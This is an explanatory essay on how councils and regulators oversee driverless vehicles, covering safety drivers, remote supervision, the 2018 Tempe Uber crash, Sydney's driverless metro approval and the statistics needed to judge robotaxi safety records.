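Protecting workers is a legitimate aim, and a council that ignores the incomes of thousands of its residents is not neutral. But when the council pursues that aim through a rule about safety monitors, people argue about whether monitors make the cars safer when their real disagreement is about protecting drivers' incomes. The council could instead charge a fee on every robotaxi ride and pay the money to drivers who lose work. Everyone could then see how much the protection cost, and Salisbury could still get his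 ride.

Some local bodies have a more direct stake. Cab company permit holders and drivers have votes on the taxi committee that asked San Diego's transit board to oppose driverless cars and keep them out of the airport, according to Times of San Diego. The transit board itself runs buses and trolleys that compete with Waymo for passengers. Madison's rule that no one should judge their own cause applies to them as much as to Waymo. They may know a great deal about how the cars behave at a taxi stand or a trolley station, and their evidence should be heard, but someone without a competing business should make the decision.

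The British guidance lists existing taxi policy as something a council may consider, so an English council could try to refuse a service to protect local drivers. But it would have to give that reason in writing, and voters who wanted the service could hold it against the council at the next election.

### What a council can judge

A city council has no engineers who can tell whether a driving system will notice a cyclist at dusk. Even San Francisco, home to more technical talent than almost any other city, had to compile its list of incidents from secondhand reports. A town of 20,000 people would have nobody to read a safety case and might copy a neighboring town's decision.

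In Britain, national agencies decide whether the vehicle can drive itself safely, and the council decides whether the service suits the place. These questions overlap in practice, since a car that stops in front of a fire station is both driving badly and causing a local nuisance. San Francisco's firefighters discovered a weakness in the driving by watching the cars at fires, and the state had given its approvals without requiring the companies to count such cases.

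So a city often holds evidence that the regulator needs, whether or not the city has the authority to decide. A city with that authority can also lack evidence it needs. An English council, for example, can refuse a fleet, but it will have little idea how often the cars stall unless somebody makes the company report it.

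## The case for keeping a person on board or on watch

A regulator or council decides whether a service may run before it opens. Transport unions also want a person present while the vehicle runs, because no application can anticipate every problem. The California Teamsters backed two bills that would have required a trained human in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds, a class that includes full-size buses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and the other in 2024. In Britain, the rail union RMT has long opposed driverless trains on the London Underground, partly because somebody may have to lead passengers out of a deep tunnel.

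Suppose smoke rises from under the back seats of a driverless bus on a bridge. An attendant may smell it before a camera shows anything. She can open the doors, keep passengers out of traffic, and help a man with a walker down the step. Control center staff can tell passengers over a loudspeaker to get off, but they can't physically help them. Even on ordinary nights, somebody has to strap in a wheelchair, wake a passenger asleep at the last stop, or sit near a teenager whom a stranger is bothering.

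People can also improvise. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an "indispensable asset", though safety specialists tend to treat it as a liability. A bus driver who finds a power line across the road might back up, wave down the bus behind her and let her passengers wait in a shop, though no procedure tells her to. If the designers of an autonomous bus never imagined a fallen line, they can't have tested how the bus would respond to one.

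The unions also want to protect jobs, and they say so. That interest is a reason to check what a person on board can do, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong. The cost per ride of employing one also varies a good deal. The monitor in the vetoed Minneapolis ordinance would have added about $14 or $15 to each robotaxi ride. An attendant who costs $40 an hour, on a bus that picks up 40 people an hour, adds $1 per rider.

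### What each kind of supervisor can do

| Role | Place | What the person can do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | Brake and steer | About two seconds, if she is watching the road |
| Attendant | With the passengers | Help people, lead them out, perhaps drive slowly by hand after a breakdown | Seconds to reach a passenger, but too long to prevent a crash |
| Remote driver | Control center | Steer and brake over a video link | Too long for emergencies at speed |
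| Remote assistant | Control center | Answer the vehicle's question or suggest a path | Seconds if someone is free, minutes if there is a queue |
| Technical supervisor (Germany) | Control center | Approve a maneuver, switch off the driving system, talk to passengers | The vehicle has to wait safely for an answer |

A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and her commands take more time to reach the vehicle. *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights* puts the limit for the whole loop, including her response, at 170 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.4 meters. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 people drive a simulated city route remotely, with a delay of 150 milliseconds to represent ordinary mobile networks. That would leave the driver 20 milliseconds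 to respond, which is too little time for anyone to react to a surprise. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, cite earlier research that concluded it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. These constraints limit remote driving to speeds below about 10 miles per hour and to vehicles that have already pulled over.

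Remote assistance avoids much of this problem because the vehicle keeps driving itself. A robotaxi blocked by a moving van stops and sends camera images with a question, and a remote assistant answers or picks a path. But *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that many failures required police or firefighters to contact the remote staff or disable the car by hand. Emergency crews thus end up supervising the vehicles, which is not their job. The California DMV now requires companies to answer crews' calls within 30 seconds and to clear their fleets from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. It also sets licensing and training standards for remote staff.

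Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can look after several vehicles without watching any of them continuously. Suppose a driverless bus can pass a broken-down truck only by crossing a solid line. The bus stops and proposes the maneuver, and the supervisor approves or refuses it. Even with her approval, the bus must not carry out a maneuver that would endanger somebody. The supervisor can also switch the driving system off, and she must contact the passengers when the vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop. The law gives her decisions that can wait, which is usually not true of a safety driver's decisions.

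### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on chemical plants and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and makes the remaining parts harder. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm has to keep watch instead, and someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

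Taking over is difficult as well. Manual skills fade without use, yet an operator usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, when she needs more skill than in normal operation. She also needs to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a safety driver who looks up from her phone has only a second or two to understand the situation.

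Bainbridge's last objection, that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task", would apply even to someone who never got bored. If engineers installed the computer because it judges faster and better than a person, the person can't check each judgment as it happens and can only assess whether the results look acceptable.

Recent evidence suggests a gentler decline than the half-hour figure implies. In a driving simulator, *Mind the road* found no significant overall effect of time on how quickly people responded to hazards. Their responses slowed slightly over time when the car was partly automated and stayed about the same when they drove themselves. These small changes in average response time may understate the danger, because a driver who has responded promptly all evening can still look away at the wrong moment.

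Employers have tried to hold people's attention by giving them something to do. Some trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to show she is awake. According to *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), drivers learn to work these devices by habit and can keep responding correctly after their attention has drifted. Bainbridge made the same complaint about having operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

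### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

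| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
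| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the system off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. But no sound or light alerted the operator when the pause began.

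Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in an independent British test on a closed course, the standard car also avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply.

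Vasquez had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Even so, the investigators treated the lapse as an example of a common human weakness. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. People get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, and the NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation.

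Uber had the means to monitor its operators. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two employees, but the company removed the second, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews they did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

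Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she had been reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone while a show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame for putting her in the car alone.

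### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and was written before anyone knew whether the operator would face charges. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

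One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that measured the water level directly, and an indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave less attention to the designers of the control room or to managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

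Vasquez fits this description only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand their plant, while she was breaking a rule her employer had taught her, and she had enough control to prevent the death. It seems fair to hold her responsible for looking away. But Uber chose to rely on a task that people do badly, remove her colleague and leave the recordings unwatched. Its managers had far more time to think about those choices than she had to brake. Elish's idea doesn't excuse the person at the wheel, and it is most useful as a warning about how blame gets divided.

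Design also affects how much control such a person has. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake traffic on a country road in a simulator. In every automated run, the car steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough, then took over again after the driver let go.

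Drivers whose steering clashed more with the automation's felt less understood by the car, and several said that resistance from the wheel weakened their sense of control. Gentle guidance that matched what they wanted to do had the opposite effect. Each run lasted less than two minutes and the drivers knew that failures might come, so the experiment can't show how they would respond during a long, uneventful shift. It does suggest that a company that expects a person to take over when the automation fails should make sure the system doesn't resist their steering.

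### When every car asks at once

Most robotaxis no longer carry anyone to take the wheel, so remote staff now do much of the supervising. On an ordinary day they have plenty of capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California sent remote staff about 73 requests an hour, which one or two people could handle if each request took a minute.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

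Waymo explained the failure in a statement that appears in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, creating a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. A city would need to know how many cars stopped and for how long, as well as the number of crossings.

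*When Stopping Fails* mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If 700 cars sent that team a question at the same moment and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait ten minutes in the junction. If confusion on the streets meant each answer took three minutes, it would wait half an hour. Cars that get through may ask again at the next dark signal, which adds to the backlog.

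Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and on most days they probably do make doubtful crossings safer. But they depended on cars needing help at different times. A driver in each car could have crossed the junction without waiting for anybody. This is a serious argument for the unions' side, because each added vehicle would bring its own person on board, while a control center can be overwhelmed.

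The company told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reported. As part of its remedy for overloaded human supervisors, it also planned a software update so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively" and need less help. That may well have been right for power cuts, but an earthquake could also bring down the mobile networks that connect cars to their supervisors. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

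### How many vehicles can one person help?

Colley and colleagues tested this with 23 people who had no experience of remote operation. Each sat at a screen and had two minutes to guide between one and four simulated vehicles through roadworks, with all the requests arriving together. They used three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points, and choosing from paths the vehicle suggested.

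Average workload rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one vehicle to 9.5 with four. As the number of vehicles grew, people missed more requests and left vehicles waiting longer. The method people used to set a path mattered about as much as the number of vehicles. Choosing a suggested path produced an average workload of 6.1, compared with 9.7 for drawing one, and left vehicles waiting the least. Drawing worked especially badly with four vehicles.

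In the experiment, people could help more vehicles when they did less of the driving. Germany's law divides the work in a similar way, with the vehicle proposing and the supervisor approving. This method works only while the vehicle can suggest a usable path, which it might fail to do at a fallen power line. The experiment left out signal delays, which would make the work harder, but trained staff would presumably do better than these volunteers. The experiment doesn't establish a safe ratio of people to vehicles, but it suggests that assigning one person to a large fleet is risky when many vehicles run into trouble at once.

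Better displays may help somewhat. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people watch a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Some trials used screens, some a vest that vibrated to show where the danger was, and some both. People rated their own awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, and reported no extra workload, even when the screens were off.

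That last result is a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ratings of this kind were more closely linked to people's confidence than to what they knew. The hazards also began about ten seconds into each trial, too soon for participants to get bored. A vibrating vest could be a good alarm for a supervisor whose attention has wandered, but researchers would need to test it several hours into a quiet shift.

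### Duties that suit a person

Vehicles should rely mostly on automatic braking to prevent a crash in the last two seconds. Bainbridge similarly concluded that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build such a plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that standard, a bus that is safe only while somebody watches it perfectly isn't ready for passengers.

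Safety drivers still make sense during testing, and California requires a phase with them. An early prototype makes enough mistakes to keep its driver alert. The risk from inattention grows later, when the system fails once in several months and the company is tempted to save on staff. At that stage, the company needs short shifts, a second person in the car and supervisors who review the recordings. Bainbridge warned that planting artificial faults to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting the system.

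Remote staff can make unhurried decisions about a vehicle that has already stopped somewhere safe. They can approve a detour, talk to a frightened passenger or tell a firefighter how to move the car. An authority that relies on them should ask for evidence that they can do the job, just as it would ask for evidence that the brakes work. A company could run a drill in which every car in a city asks for help within five minutes, and report the longest response time. It should also show what the cars do when the connection fails.

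Someone has to be on board to evacuate and care for passengers, but that person doesn't have to watch the road. An attendant who walks through the bus can more easily notice smoke or a sick passenger than a monitor who must stay in the driver's seat. The permit should spell out her duties, because a rule that only requires a human in the vehicle may get her blamed for things she could not have prevented. If the duties include driving the bus by hand after a breakdown, she will need practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, and an attendant could do this by driving one trip a day.

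## What driverless railways show about approval before service

Railways have the longest experience of prior approval for autonomous transit. Trains have carried passengers with no staff on board since the 1980s, and governments normally require a safety authority to approve a new line before it opens. This practice predates automation and also covers small changes. In November 2026 the British rail regulator, ORR, authorized an ordinary new station in Bristol before passengers could use it.

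### Stopping by default

A driverless train's computer constantly compares the train's stopping distance with the length of clear track ahead, which the signaling system reports. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 meters per second, a train whose brakes slow it by 1 meter per second squared needs 27.8² ÷ 2, or about 386 meters, to stop. If the system takes a second to react, the train travels another 28 meters. The train therefore brakes once the clear track ahead shrinks to 414 meters.

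The train's brakes stay off only while valid messages keep arriving, so the train stops if its radio fails. The signaling then holds back the trains behind it. No equivalent system holds back the vehicles behind a robotaxi that stops in traffic.

A driverless train does not need to recognize a child on the track if barriers keep children off the line, and an inspector can check those barriers.

Engineers can sometimes prove that software follows the rules for keeping trains apart, because those rules are few and exact. For line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, the manufacturer Matra wrote the safety-critical code using a mathematical method called B. Its engineers proved nearly 28,000 small theorems, which together showed that the code met its specification, and later testing found no errors in that code. The proof could not show that the specification was right or that the brakes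 worked, so the line still needed physical tests. Nobody has specified a task such as recognizing a child precisely enough to allow a similar proof for a robotaxi.

### Paris and the wider record

Line 14 has run for 28 years without a fatal collision or derailment. In 2000, on the city's line 12, a driver took a bend too fast and his train derailed, injuring 24 people. Automatic speed control prevents that kind of accident.

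The French state has two chances to refuse a new line. Under a procedure introduced in 2003, the prefect, who represents the central government, must approve a preliminary safety file before construction and a final one before service. An independent assessor reports on the evidence. Line 14's extension to Orly airport opened under these rules in June 2024, a month before the Paris Olympics. Settling the design years before such a deadline helps, because a refusal costs much less at that stage.

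Driverless lines elsewhere have had serious accidents. In 1993 a train in Osaka ran through its last stop into the buffers and injured more than 200 people. In 2019 a train in Yokohama set off the wrong way and hit the buffers. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the missing signal should have stopped the train, but the motors kept running in their previous direction. In 2021 an automatic train in Kuala Lumpur collided with an empty one that an employee was driving by hand, injuring more than 200 people. In 2022 a platform door on a driverless line in Shanghai trapped a passenger, who died.

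These are only the best-known cases, but they are few for lines that carry perhaps 6 billion passengers a year. It is harder to say how much prior approval contributed to that safety. Authorities approved the lines that had accidents as well as those that didn't, and there are no unapproved driverless metros to compare them with. Most of the safety might have come from closed track, whatever the rules were.

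### Sydney sets a date

Sydney shows more clearly how approval works, because the people involved disagreed in public. In 2024 the city was preparing to extend its driverless metro by 15.5 km, under the harbor and the city center. The state agency Sydney Metro was responsible for the project, and a private company, Metro Trains Sydney (MTS), would run the trains. Under Australian law, a railway operator needs accreditation from the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR). Sydney Metro's *Rolling Stock Acceptance* (2024) confirms that the passenger trains run under the operator's accreditation, so MTS had to satisfy the regulator.

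An operator must apply again whenever the scope or nature of its railway changes. ONRSR's *Notifications of Change vs Variation of Accreditation* lists a change in the grade of automation as an example, so an operator can't take the staff off its trains without a new application.

On July 7, 2024, the state's transport minister, Jo Haylen, announced a target opening date of August 4, subject to final tests and the regulator's approval. Four days later the Fire Brigade Employees Union, which was in a dispute over funding, banned its members from all Metro drills and from preparing emergency plans for the line. *Chatswood Metro Line Opening Date Delayed*, published by In the Cove, reproduces the order. An opposition member told parliament that on July 12 the regulator had told a meeting of more than 20 senior officials that the date was tight (Hansard, *Sydney Metro City and Southwest*, 2024).

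The project had undergone over 11,000 hours of testing, according to Sydney Metro's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). But Boon (2024), in *The New City and Southwest Metro Line Will No Longer Open*, reported that four more exercises with the fire service had to take place before approval. Hours of smooth running reveal little about how to get 1,150 passengers out of a tunnel when there are no staff on the train. Passengers on the existing part of the line had been stuck for hours that same month.

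Haylen postponed the opening on July 30, five days before the target date, and would not name a new one. Gramenz explained in *Start-date tunnel vision as under-city metro delayed* that the bus timetables still changed on August 4 to feed a railway that wasn't running. The regulator, ONRSR, said in its *Media Statements 2024* (2024) that the target date was "neither ONRSR's to set nor comment on". It said it would assess the evidence as quickly as it could but needed enough time to do so.

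### The shock at Barangaroo

The last of the four exercises, an evacuation drill near Barangaroo station, took place on August 1, two days after the postponement. A firefighter on the emergency walkway received an electric shock while trying to open a train door. An ambulance took him to a hospital, which found no lasting problem and released him.

FBEU's *Sitrep 46 2024*, the union's bulletin, called the drill "a complete failure of the operator's emergency management plans" because the control center had confirmed that the power was off. MTS's *Electric Shock Incident* gives a different account. A voltage can remain between the train and the walkway even after staff cut the overhead power, because the running rails carry current back to the substations and are insulated from the ground. MTS measured up to about 120 volts. It said that this met the European standard and that the firefighters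 had departed from the agreed scenario.

Both accounts may be accurate. The voltage could have met the standard, and the firefighter may not have known that a train with its power off could shock him. A drill should uncover that kind of gap in knowledge, and real fires don't follow agreed scenarios.

The train's logs also show that the evacuation depended on a controller who wasn't on board. The doors closed automatically after ten minutes, as designed, and reopening them required the controller's permission. The firefighters pulled one emergency release seven times while passenger alarms were also going off on the controller's screen. The doors opened about three minutes later. MTS then promised to study how controllers handle several alarms at once. Waymo's remote staff faced a larger version of this problem during San Francisco's power failure.

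On August 9 ONRSR announced that it had received the evidence supporting the safety case. It approved the line on August 15 and called the launch date "a matter for the NSW government", according to The Nightly's *Sydney Metro*. The government chose Monday, August 19, and the line opened 15 days after the original target.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Produce the evidence | MTS and Sydney Metro, with the fire service in the emergency exercises |
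| Assess the evidence | ONRSR |
| Announce opening dates | The minister and her transport agencies |
| Refuse to open | ONRSR, by withholding accreditation, or the government, by keeping the stations shut |

The firefighters had no legal power to refuse, but the exercises could not go ahead without them, so their ban worked almost like a veto while it lasted. Haylen named industrial action as one cause of the delay, and the union denied it. The regulator's warning about the timetable came a day after the ban began, so it doesn't show whether August 4 was realistic before the ban.

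### Closing an open railway

The next extension, to Bankstown, converted a surface railway whose oldest stations date from 1895. The government had said the line would be closed for up to 12 months. It closed in September 2024 and reopened 25 months later, on October 30, 2026, and the whole project from Chatswood to Bankstown cost 23 billion Australian dollars, twice the first estimate, according to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026).

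Much of the work was to keep people and objects off the track. Rail Express' *Opening of Sydney Metro extension delayed until 2026* reports that crews put up 28.3 km of fencing, some of it to separate the metro from freight trains. They also installed 360 platform doors and 170 mechanical gap fillers, which extend from the platform to stop people from stepping into the gap beside the train. Sydney Metro attributed the delay to the complexity of the conversion and to industrial action, not to the regulator.

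Long before the opening, MTS and Sydney Metro needed ONRSR's approval even to start moving test trains, which they did in April 2025. The first train took five hours to reach Campsie, a trip that now takes about 11 minutes. Early tests ran at 25 km/h and later ones at up to 100 km/h. Also in April, an open train door on the part of the metro already in service prompted a safety review, as City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review* reported.

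Trial running, a rehearsal of normal service and emergencies, began in late July 2026 and lasted five weeks. Until then, every test train had an operator on hand. Sydney Metro's *Southwest Metro completes trial running phase* (2026) reports more than 130 scenarios, including a simulated fire on a moving train, after which emergency crews evacuated about 300 volunteers.

By September 1 the project had completed 5,800 of the 9,000 testing hours and 24,235 of the 30,000 km it needed. That is about 4 km per hour of testing, so many of those hours must have been spent with trains standing still or on equipment such as platform doors. Readers therefore can't learn much from a headline figure like "11,000 hours of testing" unless they know what the testers were doing.

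Problems continued close to the opening. On October 2, the radio station 2GB reported in *‘Epic stuff up’* (2026) that some carriage doors couldn't open. The fire service had also been asking since 2018 for hydrants at the old stations, where a typical platform is about 160 meters long and a single hose is 30 meters. When City Hub asked about this before the opening for *Frustration As Sydney Metro Extension Hindered By Lack Of Fire Hydrants*, Sydney Metro replied that it was still talking to the regulator and the emergency services. Passengers could not tell from that answer whether the stations would get hydrants or why the line might be safe without them.

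### What a street can borrow

The required 30,000 km of test runs can be enough for Bankstown because a railway's safety case rests mainly on the fence, the doors and the signaling, and the runs only have to show that these work as designed. On an open street, the safety case depends much more on driving experience, so a robotaxi regulator that copied the railway's mileage requirement would get very little of the assurance it provides on a railway.

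A city can close part of a street to other traffic. A driverless bus on a walled-off busway would face far fewer unexpected events than one in mixed traffic, and a warning signal at a tram crossing helps keep the track clear, as a fence would. But full separation can be very expensive and disruptive, as Bankstown shows, and a robotaxi that could run only behind fences would be of little use as a taxi.

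The approval procedure for driverless railways transfers to robotaxis more easily than the engineering does. Sydney's regulator approved testing separately from passenger service, and train speeds rose in steps. Emergency crews practiced on the trains before the public boarded. San Francisco's firefighters, by contrast, learned how robotaxis behave around hoses while fighting real fires. A regulator could require a robotaxi company to test its cars for a few nights on a closed street with fire engines, caution tape and officers waving cars back.

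A metro takes years to plan and build, which gives a government time to write rules for it. Robotaxis can arrive within days, so a rule requiring prior approval has to be in place before they do.

### Whether the regulator would hold firm

Haylen told reporters that she was "not in the business of putting additional pressure" on the regulator, but naming a date and rescheduling the buses put some pressure on it anyway. The opposition mocked her for missing the date, but she could defend the delay because the regulator was independent. In parliament she asked her critics if they would have opened the line without its approval, and few politicians would want to say yes.

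Because ONRSR is a national body, it has some protection from a state government. In April 2024, a few months before the metro decision, its prosecution of NSW Trains ended in a fine of 150,000 Australian dollars over a derailment that killed two workers. The same state government that wanted the metro open owns NSW Trains. The regulator also has to consider people who think it approves too readily. In 2022, a rail union successfully challenged one of its approvals, arguing that a freight company had not consulted its workers enough (ONRSR, 2024). The company then appealed.

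Still, holding firm for 15 days was a mild test, because ONRSR never had to tell the government that a finished railway would stand idle for a year. It approved the line six days after announcing that it had the evidence. That may have been plenty of time, since it had been assessing material as it arrived, but the public had little way to check. In June 2024, a review of the rail safety law had recommended that ONRSR be more open about its regulatory work. Publishing how it resolved the dispute over the Barangaroo drill would have been a good first step.

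The state was more careful about dates the next time. It had aimed to open the Bankstown line in September 2026, but by July Sydney Metro's *Let's go Southwest Metro moves operational readiness* gave the opening only as "later this year", with the exact date to follow trial running and the regulator's approvals. Any government awaiting a robotaxi launch could also leave the exact date open until testing and approvals are complete, with no disadvantage.

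## How much a safety record can prove

A robotaxi regulator has to rely on the driving record far more than a railway regulator does, so it needs to know how much a given number of miles can prove. A few million miles can be enough to judge the risk of injury, but judging the risk of death takes hundreds of millions.

### The rule of three

A driverless car that has covered n miles without injuring anyone may still have a true injury rate above zero, because it could have been lucky. Its record does limit how high that rate could plausibly be, since the higher the rate, the less likely the car would be to cover n miles without an injury.

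Let r be the chance of an injury in any one mile. The car gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − r, and through n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. By convention, we rule out an injury rate if a car with that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all n miles safely. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without an injury, the highest rate we can't rule out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this limit a 95 percent upper bound, and the formula the rule of three.

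The rule works for trips as well as miles. A bus that has run 50,000 trips without trouble has a trouble rate below 3/50,000, or about one trip in 16,700. If only the last 2,000 trips used the current software, the upper limit for that version is about one trip in 667.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that one mishap doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful for robotaxis, because their software changes and the whole fleet shares the same faults.

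### Deaths take the longest

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles with 55 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before the public used them.

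The benchmark has changed since then. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, which raises the required distance to about 294 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same period, which lowers it to about 267 million. The council counts deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA counts only those within 30 days.

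Waymo now drives such distances. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them since December. At that pace they would have passed 294 million in August. But the rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco rammed a row of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Although nobody would blame the Waymo, human crash rates include cars that somebody else hit, so a fair count has to include this crash too.

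With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the required distance becomes 465 million miles. With two deaths, they become 6.3 and 617 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes, because earlier estimates relied on a bell curve that is inaccurate for such small numbers.

If Waymo's cars really killed 80 percent fewer people per mile than the average driver, there would be about an 87 percent chance that 617 million miles of driving would be enough to prove that their death rate was lower. At its early 2026 pace, the company would reach that mileage in early 2028, or sooner if the fleet grows as planned. Even then, the national death rate is a poor comparison for city driving because it includes deaths on rural highways and motorcycles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates, and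 it publishes no separate figure for deaths.

Small improvements take far longer to prove than large ones. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes 11 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet causes 20 percent fewer deaths, and about 51 billion to show a 10 percent improvement, the threshold that RAND's delay model supported. Waymo would need about 250 years to drive 51 billion miles at its current pace. A regulator could adopt the 10 percent rule but could not learn from driving records in time whether a car had met it.

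### Injuries give an earlier answer

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that the equivalent result for injuries would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far every week in early 2026. No fleet that large goes long without an injury, so researchers count its crashes and compare them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

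*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles its cars drove in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

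| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

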